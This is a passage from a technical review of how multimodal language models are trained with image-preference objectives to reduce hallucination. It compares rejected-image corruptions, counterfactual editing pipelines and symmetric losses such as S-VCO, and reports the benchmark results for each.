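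Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with different amounts of image noise and found the fewest hallucinations on Object HalBench at 500 noise steps. They suggest that with fewer steps the original and noisy images are too similar for the preference to be clear, and that with more steps the model can tell them apart too easily. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, also found 500 steps best when they added noise to the whole image.

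The best number of noise steps was higher in *MCM-DPO*, which trains models to write alt text, the short image descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. It uses CIDEr and similar measures to score how much a model's wording overlaps with alt text written by people. CIDEr was 188.3 at 300 steps, 194.6 at 500, 208.0 at 700 and 204.2 at 1,000. Weak noise clearly did worse, but adding more noise beyond 700 steps made little difference, and one of the other overlap measures was still rising at 1,000.

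### Black images, rotation and augmentations

Setting every pixel to zero gives a black image. This removes all of the original's content, so the black image is correctly labeled as rejected whenever the answer depends on the image at all. Because the comparison is close to one between having an image and having none, it can teach the model that images matter but not how to tell one scene from another.

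Rotation has the opposite problem. Fu and colleagues turned images by 10 to 80 degrees, which removes little beyond the corners. A hydrant is still recognizable when tilted, so most answers remain true of the rotated image, and most of these images are wrongly labeled as rejected. The exceptions are answers about direction or position, such as which way a dog faces. Fu and colleagues explain rotation's poor results differently, saying that it greatly changes the visual tokens the model receives although the content is the same. Both explanations could be right.

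The augmentations in Wang and colleagues' comparison come from MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders without labels. It combines random crops with flips, blurring and color changes, and trains the encoder to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly. Although these alterations are meant to preserve content, which makes them an odd choice for a rejected image, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was lower with them (32.3) than with the same loss and no image term (40.3). Labeling a copy as rejected when it still fits the answer may do limited harm if the model represents the two images similarly, because the gradients then nearly cancel. Most of the benefit would then come from the minority of copies in which a small crop removed something the answer mentions.

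A random photograph is a useful contrast to a corrupted image because it isn't damaged. Labeling it as the rejected image is almost always correct, since a photograph of a kitchen rarely shows a hydrant on a corner. But a glance at the scene shows that the answer doesn't fit. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training with random images gave a score of 40.7, no better than leaving the image term out.

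### Damaging only what the answer mentions

Jiang and colleagues' method, MFPO, tries to hide the evidence for an answer and leave the rest of the picture alone. It builds each rejected image in three steps:

1. Link the words of the text in a graph, with stronger links between words that are close together or similar in meaning. Rank the words with a variant of PageRank, an algorithm that scores each item by the scores of the items linked to it, and keep the top few as keywords.
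2. Use a version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images, to find the region that belongs to each keyword.
3. Add diffusion noise to those regions only. If SAM finds no region, add noise to the whole image.

Jiang and colleagues checked 100 random examples of keyword selection by hand and judged that 86% of the keywords named important objects. In another sample of 100 images, SAM found the right region in over 90%. If the two errors are independent, the noise covers an important object in about 77% of cases. A newer segmentation model, LISA, found the right region more than 95% of the time, which leaves keyword selection as the less accurate step.

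They also compared this with coarser noise on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Rejected image | MMHalBench score (higher is better) | Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No image term | 2.46 | 21.9 |
| Noise on the whole image | 2.56 | 21.7 |
| Noise on a random 20% of the image | 2.45 | 16.5 |
| Noise on the keyword regions | 2.69 | 13.4 |

On CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, corrupting only a random part of the image achieved more than half of the total gain over whole-image noise. Corrupting the keyword regions instead added another 3.1 points. On MMHalBench, corrupting random regions gave no improvement and only corrupting keyword regions clearly helped, perhaps because the benchmark's questions are about particular things that a random region usually misses.

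Jiang and colleagues also report a much larger advantage over mDPO. When both methods were trained on the RLHF-V data, MFPO had a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 13.4 and mDPO 29.3. The gap overstates the effect of the region noise, because their run with no image term scored 21.9, already much better than mDPO. Part of the difference must come from the training set-up. For example, MFPO trains on easy examples before hard ones, and without that ordering its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> rose to 16.0.

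LPOI, the ranking method of Pesaran zadeh and colleagues, masks an important object and then gradually restores it over a series of images. The series covers several strengths of corruption, including half-restored objects, which are harder cases than missing ones. Li and colleagues report a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 24.3 for LPOI on both the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, against 30.7 and 33.3 in the mDPO reruns. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination was slightly higher with LPOI than with mDPO on the 7B model (26.4 against 24.5) and lower on the 13B model (22.3 against 25.0). LPOI changes the loss as well as the images, so we can't tell from these scores how much the masking contributes.

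### Where the rankings agree and disagree

Four of the studies also trained a model without the image term, which gives a baseline for judging each corruption. In this table, the IRIS column gives AMBER's Hal rate, and the others give CHAIR<sub>s</sub> on Object HalBench. Lower is better for both metrics, and only comparisons within a column mean much.

| Rejected image | mDPO, Bunny-3B | CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B | IRIS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
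|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image term | 40.3 | 9.2 | 25.4 | 21.9 |
| Random image | 40.7 | 10.9 | 21.6 | – |
| Black image | – | 9.4 | 19.3 | – |
| Rotation | – | 7.8 | – | – |
| Crop | 27.0 | 5.8 | 15.7 | – |
| Noise on the whole image | – | 4.9 | 11.3 | 21.7 |
| Noise on keyword regions | – | – | – | 13.4 |

Crops beat black and random images in every study that compared them. In CHiP, black and random images worked no better than leaving out the image term, so a poor choice of rejected image can waste the extra computation. In IRIS, black and random images helped, but less than crops or noise.

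It is less certain that noise works better than crops. In CHiP, noise leads by 0.9 points, or about three descriptions in a benchmark of 300. IRIS shows a wider lead, but only late in training, which runs in rounds with fresh answers from the model each time. After one round, the Hal rate ranged from 17.5 with noise to 20.4 with random images. After two, it had fallen to 11.3 with noise, 15.7 with crops and 19.3 with black images, but had risen to 21.6 with random images. A short trial run might therefore show little of the difference between corruptions.

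MFPO got a different result from both with whole-image noise, which lowered CHAIR<sub>s</sub> by almost half in CHiP but by only 0.2 points in MFPO. The loss can't explain much of the difference, because the image terms are the same and IRIS and MFPO both add an anchor. The strength of the noise, the base model and the order of the examples all differ. On the evidence so far, whole-image noise can work very well, but not reliably.

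Black images did much better in the alt-text work. *MCM-DPO* reports CIDEr scores of 208.0 with noise, 205.2 with crops, 200.4 with black images, 194.7 with random images and 191.4 with rotation. On ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, black images came second, at 39.4 against 39.5 for noise. This may be because the model also receives the text of the social media post, which often hints at what the picture shows, so a comparison with a black image can teach it to rely on the picture instead of the post. The objective is also different, with four of its seven terms using a rejected image and three of those four also changing the answer or the post. Both scores measure overlap with human wording, so they might not show a rise in hallucinations.

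The choice of corruption mattered less here than the choice of objective. Even rotation, the worst of the five, scored far above ordinary DPO's 157.7. The ranking of random images in this study is doubtful because their scores on all four measures are identical to those of a run that left out three of the loss terms, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, compared five kinds of rejected image on LLaVA-1.5-7B, under mDPO and under their own method, SymMPO. Noisy images, generated pictures and similar photographs all did better than black or cropped images. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.8. If the pixel values have the same scale, this would correspond to about step 220 in the schedule above, which is much milder than CHiP's 500 steps.

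The poor result for crops fits Wang and colleagues' comparison. Liu and colleagues kept half the width and half the height, or a quarter of the area. If mDPO's percentages refer to the area kept, this falls in the 20–50% range, where mDPO also did worse. SymMPO has difficulty with black images, the only kind with which it failed to beat mDPO. It trains on a correct answer for each rejected image as well as for the true one, and Liu and colleagues point out that a black image has no meaningful answer to most questions. mDPO doesn't need a separate answer for the rejected image.

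Both CHiP and MCM-DPO conclude that rejected images should resemble the true ones. That explains why random images do badly, but similarity can't be the only requirement, because rotation preserves almost everything and still does poorly. A good rejected image seems to be one that removes the evidence for the answer and keeps the rest of the scene. The two papers share several authors, including the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

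### Choosing answers by their reward without the image

Removing the image altogether is the limit of corruption. Li and colleagues use this case to decide which answers to train on, in addition to the usual comparison between two images. After an initial round of supervised training on 5,700 examples, their model writes five answers to each question. For each answer they compute a reward with the image, $r_{\text{image}}$, and another without it, $r_{\text{text}}$. Both are average log-ratios per token between the current model and the one before it. The score is

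$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma \max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

with $\gamma = 0.7$. The penalty applies only when the answer has a higher reward without the image. Suppose one answer has $r_{\text{image}} = 0.30$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.50$. Its score is $0.30 - 0.7 \times 0.20 = 0.16$. Another answer with $r_{\text{image}} = 0.25$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.10$ keeps its full 0.25 and ranks higher, although its reward with the image is lower. The top answer becomes the preferred one and the bottom answer the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs with the same three terms as mDPO, using noise at step 500 for the rejected image.

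After two rounds, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was 8.7. With $r_{\text{image}}$ alone as the score it was 14.1, and with $r_{\text{text}}$ alone it was 15.2, so the reward with the image was only slightly better for picking answers than the reward without it.

The AMBER results support the penalty less strongly. The Hal rate was 11.3 with $\gamma = 0.7$, 12.5 to 13.0 with values from 0.1 to 0.5, and 14.4 with $\gamma = 1$. Li and colleagues report 12.8 for $\gamma = 0$ and 14.5 for scoring by $r_{\text{image}}$ alone, although the two settings should be identical. Given that 1.7-point gap, the advantage of $\gamma = 0.7$ over its neighbors may be partly chance. The evidence for the image term is much stronger, since removing it raised the rate from 11.3 to 25.4.

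### A procedure for choosing and checking a corruption

No study has compared all these corruptions under one loss on a recent model, so it makes sense to start from the published rankings and test a few options on the data at hand. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

1. Read a few dozen of the preferred answers and note what they depend on. If most concern particular objects, noise or masks on those objects are worth the trouble of running a segmentation model. If most describe whole scenes, start with noise on the whole image and with crops that keep less than a fifth of the area. Avoid rotation unless the answers are about orientation.

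2. Set aside examples whose answers don't depend on the picture, such as a general fact about fire hydrants. No corruption can make their labels right. They can still go into the response-preference term.

3. Make rejected images at three or four strengths for the same 100 examples. Choose the strengths by looking at the pictures, and record the noise schedule as well as the step count, or the share of the area that each crop keeps.

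4. Show each rejected image and its answer to someone who has not seen the original. Ask whether the picture clearly supports the answer, partly supports it or doesn't support it. "Clearly supports" means that the label is wrong. If this happens in more than about 10 of 100 cases, use a stronger corruption. (A count of 10 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 17%, so small differences between settings don't mean much.)

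5. Ask the same person what kind of scene the picture shows. If they usually can't tell, the corruption is probably too strong. For region methods, also check whether the noise or mask covers what the answer is about, and count keyword errors separately from segmentation errors, because they need different fixes.

6. Compute the reference model's log-probability for each answer under the true image, the rejected image and a black image. If the rejected image gives almost the same values as the black one, the corruption leaves little that the model can use. If it gives almost the same values as the true image, either the corruption is too mild or the model makes little use of the image for that answer, and the ratings from step 4 help to tell which. This check can catch cases that look fine to a person. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on text preferences lost only 9% in performance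 on 100 images when they added severe noise.

7. Train with the best one or two candidates, and add a run with no image term and a run with random images as controls. Give all of them the full training time, since the differences in IRIS appeared mostly in the second round, and repeat the closest comparison with another random seed. If a corruption doesn't beat both controls, it isn't worth the extra computation.

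## Using a different image: retrieval, generation and editing

Corrupted copies usually look corrupted, so Wu and colleagues argue that the model can learn to reject cropped or noisy pictures for their appearance without checking whether the answer fits the scene. They propose using an intact image that contradicts the answer. Such an image can come from a search for another photograph, an image generator, or an edit to the original.

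### The shortcut through damaged images

Suppose the only thing a model learned from training was to lower the answer's log-probability by 20 whenever the image looks damaged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin would be 2 on every pair and the image-preference loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.127. The model would behave exactly as before on ordinary, undamaged photographs.

Wu and colleagues don't test for this habit directly. The closest evidence is their run of mDPO with cropped images on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The MMHalBench score rose from 2.16 to 2.39, but accuracy fell from 56.0 to 50.3 on MMVP and from 59.3 to 53.2 on CV-Bench, a set of questions about counts, positions and depth. A model that had learned to use the image better should not have scored lower on these two benchmarks. But ordinary DPO on the same preference data also lowered both accuracies (to 54.3 and 57.0), so the crops can't be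 the only cause. On the newer LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, mDPO with crops left MMVP and CV-Bench accuracy almost unchanged.

The results with noise count against the objection. If models learned only to spot damage, heavy noise should be one of the worst choices because it is so easy to spot. Yet whole-image noise was the best corruption in CHiP and IRIS, and Liu and colleagues found that it did about as well as similar photographs. Using an undamaged image isn't enough to help either, since random photographs gave mDPO no benefit on Bunny. Models could still learn the shortcut, but the evidence that they rely on it is weak. It probably matters more whether the two images differ in something relevant to the answer.

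### Retrieval

Retrieval needs only a collection of photographs and an image encoder. The encoder turns each photograph into a vector, and the photograph whose vector is most similar to the original's becomes the rejected image. For example, a photograph of one street corner is paired with a photograph of another. The rejected image is an ordinary photograph, so it has no image damage or traces of editing.

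The main risk is that the answer also fits the neighbor. If the other corner has a fire hydrant too, training lowers the probability of a true statement. Short answers are the most likely to fit both images. When "yes" and "no" are equally common answers to a question, an unrelated photograph has the same answer half the time, and a close neighbor probably has it more often. A long description rarely fits a second photograph completely, but many of its sentences may.

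Liu and colleagues match each image in their training set to its nearest neighbor by CLIP similarity alone. Their method also needs a preferred answer for the neighbor, so comparing the two images' answers would be an easy way to find pairs that agree.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Align*, built a check into the search. They started from 11,000 images and processed each one as follows:

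1. A strong vision-language model writes the preferred answer, then blanks out words that name objects, attributes or relations.
2. A search over CLIP embeddings returns the most similar images in the training set.
3. A model fills in the blanks with the nearest of these images as its input.
4. A sentence encoder compares the completed answer with the original. If their similarity is below 0.95, the completed answer becomes the rejected answer and the neighbor becomes the rejected image. Otherwise the search moves on to the next neighbor, and if none qualifies, the example is dropped.

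(The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the other way round. The description in the text is the one that makes sense.)

This check measures how similar the answers' wording is, not whether the original answer is true of the neighbor. Changing one color in a long description may leave the similarity above 0.95, so the check could discard some of the hardest negatives. It can also pass bad pairs when the model that fills in the blanks hallucinates, because the completed answer then differs from the original even though the original is still true of the neighbor. Asking a strong model whether the original answer is true of the neighbor would test the label directly.

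Adding the image-preference term to DPO on the same data improved results modestly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 66.3 to 68.1. Scores on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the image, changed by less than half a point. On LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, POPE scores rose by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

Xing and colleagues did not train on crops for comparison. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later tested both methods on Object HalBench, where Re-Align had a CHAIR<sub>s</sub> of 36.2 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and mDPO had 30.7. On the 13B model the scores were 38.4 and 33.3. The two methods used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images, but it provides no evidence that retrieved photographs are better than crops.

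### Generation

A text-to-image model can draw a scene in which the preferred answer is false. One way is to prompt it with the rejected answer, so that the false statement becomes true of the new picture. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues instead had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption the original image and the generator FLUX.1-dev draw the caption. The new picture then contradicts the preferred answer only where the caption left something out or got it wrong, so whether the label is right depends partly on chance.

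A prompt can't specify everything. "A street corner with no hydrant" leaves open the buildings, the weather, the light and the camera angle. Deng and colleagues treat an image as the product of three things: the detail the answer depends on, the other contents of the scene, and general factors such as style and lighting. A good rejected image would change only the detail, but a generator redraws all three. If the generated pictures share a recognizable style, the model can use that style as a shortcut for rejecting them, even when they have no visible damage.

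Deng and colleagues used CLIP similarity to measure how far their own training images drifted from the originals, on a scale where identical images score 100. Generated images averaged 72.88 and edited images 94.72.

### Editing

Wu and colleagues assembled their dataset, MVC, from two existing collections of counterfactual images, CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref. Together these contain about 128,000 pairs in which the second image has a different object, attribute, count or arrangement. The quality varies, and some altered images don't actually contradict the original description, so Wu and colleagues applied two filters:

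- The similarity under SigLIP, an encoder of the same type as CLIP, must be above 0.7. This keeps pairs that are hard to tell apart for the kind of encoder a vision-language model uses.
- The similarity under DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, must be below 0.5. This removes pairs with no clear visual difference.

MVC has 11,149 pairs, of which 7,189 change an object or attribute, 919 change a count and 3,041 change positions. Pairs that swap left and right were not filtered. For the object, attribute and count pairs, the filters kept about 12% of the source material.

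The DINOv2 filter may remove some of the best edits. If only a small hydrant has changed in a large street scene, the two images should still be very similar overall, and the filter would reject the pair. The pairs MVC keeps therefore probably differ more in their images than in their wording.

Finally, GPT-4o turned each pair of captions into a question with two answers. In one example from its instructions, the question is about the hair color and clothes of a woman sweeping the floor, and the two answers differ only in hair color ("blonde" or "black").

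Deng and colleagues instead edited the images in an existing preference dataset. Their pipeline has a planner, an editor and a verifier:

1. The planner, QwenVL-Plus, receives the image, the question and both answers. If the rejected answer contains a definite false detail, it writes an instruction that would make this detail true. Otherwise it picks something the preferred answer mentions and writes an instruction to remove or change it.
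2. The planner rewrites the preferred answer to fit the edited image, changing as few words as possible. The pipeline records which words differ.
3. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, works on square images, so the pipeline first adds white margins to the original. After the edit it cuts them off and restores the original size.
4. The verifier, again QwenVL-Plus, checks that the edit succeeded and left the rest of the scene alone. It corrects small errors in the new answer and discards pairs with larger problems.

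The margins in step 3 matter because the model could pick out the rejected image by its shape if every edited image were square and most originals were not.

About 91% of the examples were kept, giving 19,453 pairs. Of these, 10,632 concern attributes, 7,993 the presence of an object and 828 relations between objects. Each edit took 14 seconds on one H20 GPU, so editing the whole dataset would take about three and a half days at that rate.

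Yang and colleagues remove objects instead of changing them, and they keep only the images that mislead the model they want to train. An object detector, GroundingDINO, finds an object and the pipeline masks it, repeating both steps until the detector no longer finds the object. The model then describes the masked image ten times, and they keep the image if at least five descriptions mention the missing object. Typical cases are a bathroom without its sink or a railway without its train. They call these hallucination-inducing images, or HIIs. The pipeline covers the object without repainting the background, so the mask may remain visible, and Wu and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to some extent.

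### One pair from instruction to acceptance

Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *DreamRealm*, publish the log of a single edit. The question is "What is the size of the red block?" and the right answer is "Small". Their pipeline collects wrong answers that the model gives or is likely to give, in this case "Large", and edits the image to make them true. The edit went through these steps:

1. **Check the question.** The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the question from the original image without seeing either answer. It said "Small", which agreed with the dataset. It also confirmed that "Large" means something different.
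2. **Plan the edit.** The verifier wrote three instructions, from the mildest to the most drastic. The mildest was to increase the size of the red cube, and the most drastic was to make it about as tall as a nearby cylinder and adjust its shadow. The background, lighting and other objects had to stay the same.
3. **Edit the image.** GPT-Image-2 carried out the mildest instruction in 23 seconds. If the result had failed the later checks, the pipeline could have retried or moved on to the stronger instructions.
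4. **Check the quality.** The verifier scored the edit out of 5 for success, plausibility and how little else had changed. The minimum scores were 4, 3 and 4, and the edit received 5 on all three.
5. **Check the label blind.** The verifier saw only the edited image and the question, and answered that the block is large. A separate comparison confirmed that this matched the target answer.
6. **Ask a person.** An annotator judges whether the edited image supports the new answer and discards the pair if unsure. The log ends before this step.

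In an image-preference term, the answer would be "Small", the original would be the true image, and the version with the enlarged block would be the rejected image. The blind check gives the best evidence that this label is right, because the verifier isn't given the intended result of the edit. In Deng and colleagues' pipeline, the verifier receives the editing instruction, which may make it more likely to report the change.

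When an original image has several edited versions, Cui and colleagues also check the group as a whole. The verifier answers the same question for every image, and each answer must be right for its own image and wrong for all the others.

*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses counterfactual images for a different kind of training but sets similar conditions for multiple-choice questions. The edit may change only one object or attribute. It must make one wrong option clearly true and the original answer clearly false, and it must not depend on details too small to see. The editor succeeded on 4,396 of 5,079 images and cost about 643 yuan in total.

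A finished edit is still a long way from a usable pair. Cui and colleagues planned 96,320 edits. The editor produced an image for 91,986 of them, 43,169 passed the blind check and 28,960 passed human review, so people rejected a third of what the automatic checks had accepted. The result depended heavily on the type of question:

| Question about | Passed the blind check | Passed human review | Share approved |
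|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 2,763 | 2,429 | 88% |
| Presence of an object | 256 | 216 | 84% |
| Count | 24,752 | 14,552 | 59% |
| Size | 673 | 380 | 56% |

Deng and colleagues used no human review, so their 91% yield probably includes a fair number of wrong labels. The share may be well below a third, because many of their edits add or remove an object, and people usually approved such edits. Human review is cheap, at about 0.06 yuan per image for Cui and colleagues, roughly what they paid to generate one.

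### Edited images against generated ones

Deng and colleagues trained five existing methods on pairs with generated images and again on pairs with edited ones. V-DPO is another method that contrasts images, S-VCO is Wu and colleagues' objective and SymMPO is Liu and colleagues'. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, and higher is better:

| | Interleave, generated | Interleave, edited | OneVision, generated | OneVision, edited |
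|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |

The edited images did better in all ten comparisons, by about half a point on average. The consistency is more impressive than the size of the gain, although the ten runs are far from independent because they share two datasets and two base models. Deng and colleagues' own objective, IC-VCO, gained about as much.

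On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the improvement came largely from questions about whether an object is present. Accuracy on these questions in AMBER rose by 4 to 6 points for each of the five existing methods, while accuracy on relations fell by 2.0 to 2.5 points for four of them and hardly changed for S-VCO. IC-VCO gained about 2 points on object presence and lost about 5 on relations. This matches the training data, in which 41% of the edits concern object presence and 4% concern relations. If spatial relations matter, the edits should therefore cover them.

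The two datasets differed in more than their images. The edited pairs also had closely matched answers and a record of which words differ. Every method used this record to focus its loss on those words. For IC-VCO on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, the average was 62.83 with generated images, 63.10 with edited images but no focus on particular words, and 63.35 with both edited images and the focus on differing words. About half of the gain thus depended on the word record.

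Deng and colleagues also found that edited pairs were harder to learn. During training, the implicit reward correctly ranked fewer edited pairs than generated pairs. They take this as a sign that the edited images are hard negatives. Wrong labels would also lower the number ranked correctly, but if they were the main cause, the benchmark scores should not have improved.

### What MVC added

Wu and colleagues trained mDPO once on its usual data with crops and once on MVC. On LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, they report that the average relative improvement over the base model on nine measures was 1.88% with the usual data and 4.67% with MVC. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the usual data gave the larger improvement, 2.34% compared with 1.43% for MVC.

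The apparent evidence against better images from LLaVA-1.5 depends on a single benchmark, RealworldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. With crops, accuracy on it rose from 35.3 to 44.2. Without this benchmark, the average change is −0.5% with crops and +1.6% with MVC. To keep training stable, Wu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate for mDPO on MVC to 1e-7, a hundredth of the rate they used with the usual data. Most of the model's scores barely changed, so this run may be weak evidence about the images either way.

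The gain on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave does not depend on RealworldQA, but it may not come from comparing images. Ordinary DPO, which compares only answers, gained 4.70% from MVC, as much as mDPO did on the same model. DPO gained 7.54% on LLaVA-1.5. MVC's closely matched answers seem to provide much of the benefit, perhaps because a model can't choose between "blonde" and "black" by style and has to find the difference in the image.

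It is also unclear how much the filters help. Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with S-VCO on 11,149 random pairs from the source collections and gained 6.83%, compared with 8.59% for MVC. The random pairs kept their original short captions, so the two training sets differ in text as well as images. Nearly all of the gap comes from MMHalBench and MM-Vet, where GPT-4 grades free-form answers and better-written training text could matter most. The model trained on MVC scored higher on MMVP (73.0 against 71.3) but slightly lower on CV-Bench (71.0 against 71.3).

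### Aiming at the model's own mistakes

The clearest gains come from choosing edits according to what the model gets wrong. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, on several versions of their data with one loss that contrasts both answers and images:

| Training data | HallusionBench aAcc | MMVP, both images right | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench CHAIR<sub>s</sub> |
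|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.95 | 63.33 | 47.92 | 30.33 |
| Original images only | 61.82 | 62.67 | 35.42 | 11.00 |
| With untargeted edits | 69.35 | 69.33 | 34.38 | 8.00 |
| With edits based on observed mistakes | 73.87 | 74.00 | 30.21 | 13.33 |
| With edits based on observed and likely mistakes | 78.21 | 74.67 | 27.08 | 8.67 |

Higher is better in the two left columns of scores, and lower is better in the other two. Training on the original images alone cut CHAIR<sub>s</sub> by almost two thirds without improving MMVP, so a model can hallucinate much less in its descriptions and still be no better at telling similar images apart. The edited images did improve MMVP, even when they did not target the model's mistakes. Targeting those mistakes raised MMVP by a further 5 points and HallusionBench by a further 9, but did not improve Object HalBench.

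The same data raised MMVP scores by 11.3 points on Qwen3.5-9B but by only 0.7 to 3.3 points on three models whose mistakes were not used to choose the edits. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but it fits the idea that each model needs edits aimed at its own errors.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern on LLaVA-1.5-7B when they trained on preferred and rejected answers to masked images. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 52.7 to 9.3 when they masked objects at random, and to 4.0 when they kept only the images that misled the model. They then added HIIs to the data of SENTINEL, an existing method that trains on single sentences, and used them as the rejected images in an image-preference term. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 5.5 to 1.5 and AMBER's Hal rate from 14.6 to 6.7, but the model lost some general ability. They did not run the same test with crops, so some of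 this gain might have come from adding any image-preference term.

These results suggest that someone building a new dataset would gain more from collecting the model's own wrong answers and then editing images to match them than from tuning similarity thresholds.

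## Two-sided and combined objectives

A counterfactual pair usually comes with a correct answer for each image, but the image-preference term uses only one of those answers and always rejects the edited image. Some newer objectives use both answers, so each image is preferred in half of the comparisons. Others keep the one-sided comparison and change how they combine it with the comparison between answers.

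All of these objectives can be written with one building block:

$$\mathcal{C}(a, b) = -\log \sigma(a - b)$$

This loss falls as $a$ rises above $b$. The implicit reward $\hat r(m, y)$ is defined as before. The response-preference term is $\mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m, y_w), \hat r(m, y_l)\big)$, and the image-preference term is $\mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m, y_w), \hat r(m', y_w)\big)$. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an input with no image.

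### Swapping the roles of the two images

Wu and colleagues call their objective symmetrical visual contrastive optimization, or S-VCO. It requires a second image $m'$ for which $y_l$ is the right answer. If $y_w$ describes the woman sweeping the floor as blonde and $y_l$ describes her as black-haired, $m'$ must show her with black hair.

For one answer, the loss has two terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
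\mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m, y_w) &= \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(m, y_w),\ \hat r(\varnothing, y_w)\big) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m', y_w) &= \mathcal{C}\big(\hat r(\varnothing, y_w),\ \hat r(m', y_w)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The attend term falls when "blonde" gains more probability with the true image than with no image. The reject term falls when "blonde" loses probability under the contradicting image, again compared with no image. S-VCO then repeats both terms with the images' roles swapped and the other answer:

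$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m, y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m', y_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attend}}(m', y_l) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reject}}(m, y_l)$$

The no-image reward lies between the rewards for the true and contradicting images. Lowering it helps the attend term but hurts the reject term. For a given gap between the two images' rewards, the sum of the two terms is lowest when the no-image reward is halfway between them, so the model can't do well just by getting worse at guessing without an image. In the basic image-preference term, by contrast, the contradicting image may still make the answer more likely than no image would, as long as the true image makes it more likely still.

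The swap deals with the shortcut of always rejecting images that look edited. Suppose again that the model lowers every answer's log-probability by 20 whenever an image shows traces of editing, and that $\beta = 0.1$. Every implicit reward under $m'$ then falls by 2:

| Term | Before | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to $m$, with $y_w$ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Reject $m'$, with $y_w$ | 0.693 | 0.127 |
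| Attend to $m'$, with $y_l$ | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| Reject $m$, with $y_l$ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sum | 2.773 | 3.640 |

With only the first two terms, the shortcut would lower the loss from 1.386 to 0.820. With all four, it raises the loss, because the edited image is also the correct image for $y_l$, and the last two terms increase by more than the first two decrease. The same holds for a shortcut of any size, since $\mathcal{C}(a, b) + \mathcal{C}(b, a)$ is lowest when $a$ and $b$ are equal.

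S-VCO contains no term that compares two answers under one image, which seems odd given that other methods did badly without one. But the four margins add up to

$$\big[\hat r(m, y_w) - \hat r(m', y_w)\big] + \big[\hat r(m', y_l) - \hat r(m, y_l)\big]$$

and the same four rewards can be regrouped by image:

$$\big[\hat r(m, y_w) - \hat r(m, y_l)\big] + \big[\hat r(m', y_l) - \hat r(m', y_w)\big]$$

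So when training widens the total margin, it also teaches the model to prefer "blonde" for one image and "black" for the other. A general preference for either word cancels out. (Liu and colleagues' SymMPO trains on the second grouping directly, which avoids comparing rewards across images.)

S-VCO still has two weaknesses. The edited image always goes with the altered answer, so if altered answers tend to describe odder scenes, a model could learn to match edited-looking pictures with odd answers. S-VCO also has no anchor term, so it doesn't penalize the model when an answer's probability falls equally with all three inputs.

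### What S-VCO gains

Wu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models and averaged the relative change over nine measures. "Usual data" means the preference pairs that mDPO used, with crops as the rejected images, and MVC is their own set of counterfactual pairs:

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, usual data | +0.82% | −0.11% |
| mDPO, usual data | +2.34% | +1.88% |
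| DPO, MVC | +7.54% | +4.70% |
| mDPO, MVC | +1.43% | +4.67% |
| S-VCO, MVC | +12.17% | +8.59% |
| S-VCO without the swap, MVC | – | +5.98% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, both sides of MVC | – | −1.96% |

The fairest comparison is with DPO on the same data. S-VCO's average gain is 4.6 points higher than DPO's on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.9 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. MMHalBench strongly affects these averages because it counts twice, once for its score and once for its hallucination rate. Excluding it cuts S-VCO's lead roughly in half, with average gains of 9.0% for S-VCO and 6.8% for DPO on LLaVA-1.5, and 5.0% and 2.8% on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave.

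MMVP uses pairs of look-alike images, which are close to what S-VCO trains on. Accuracy on MMVP stayed at 56.0 for LLaVA-1.5 and rose from 69.0 to 73.0 for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. Wu and colleagues saved about 22 checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best benchmark average. They did this for every method, so this selection doesn't necessarily favor S-VCO, but it makes all the gains look somewhat larger than a user should expect.

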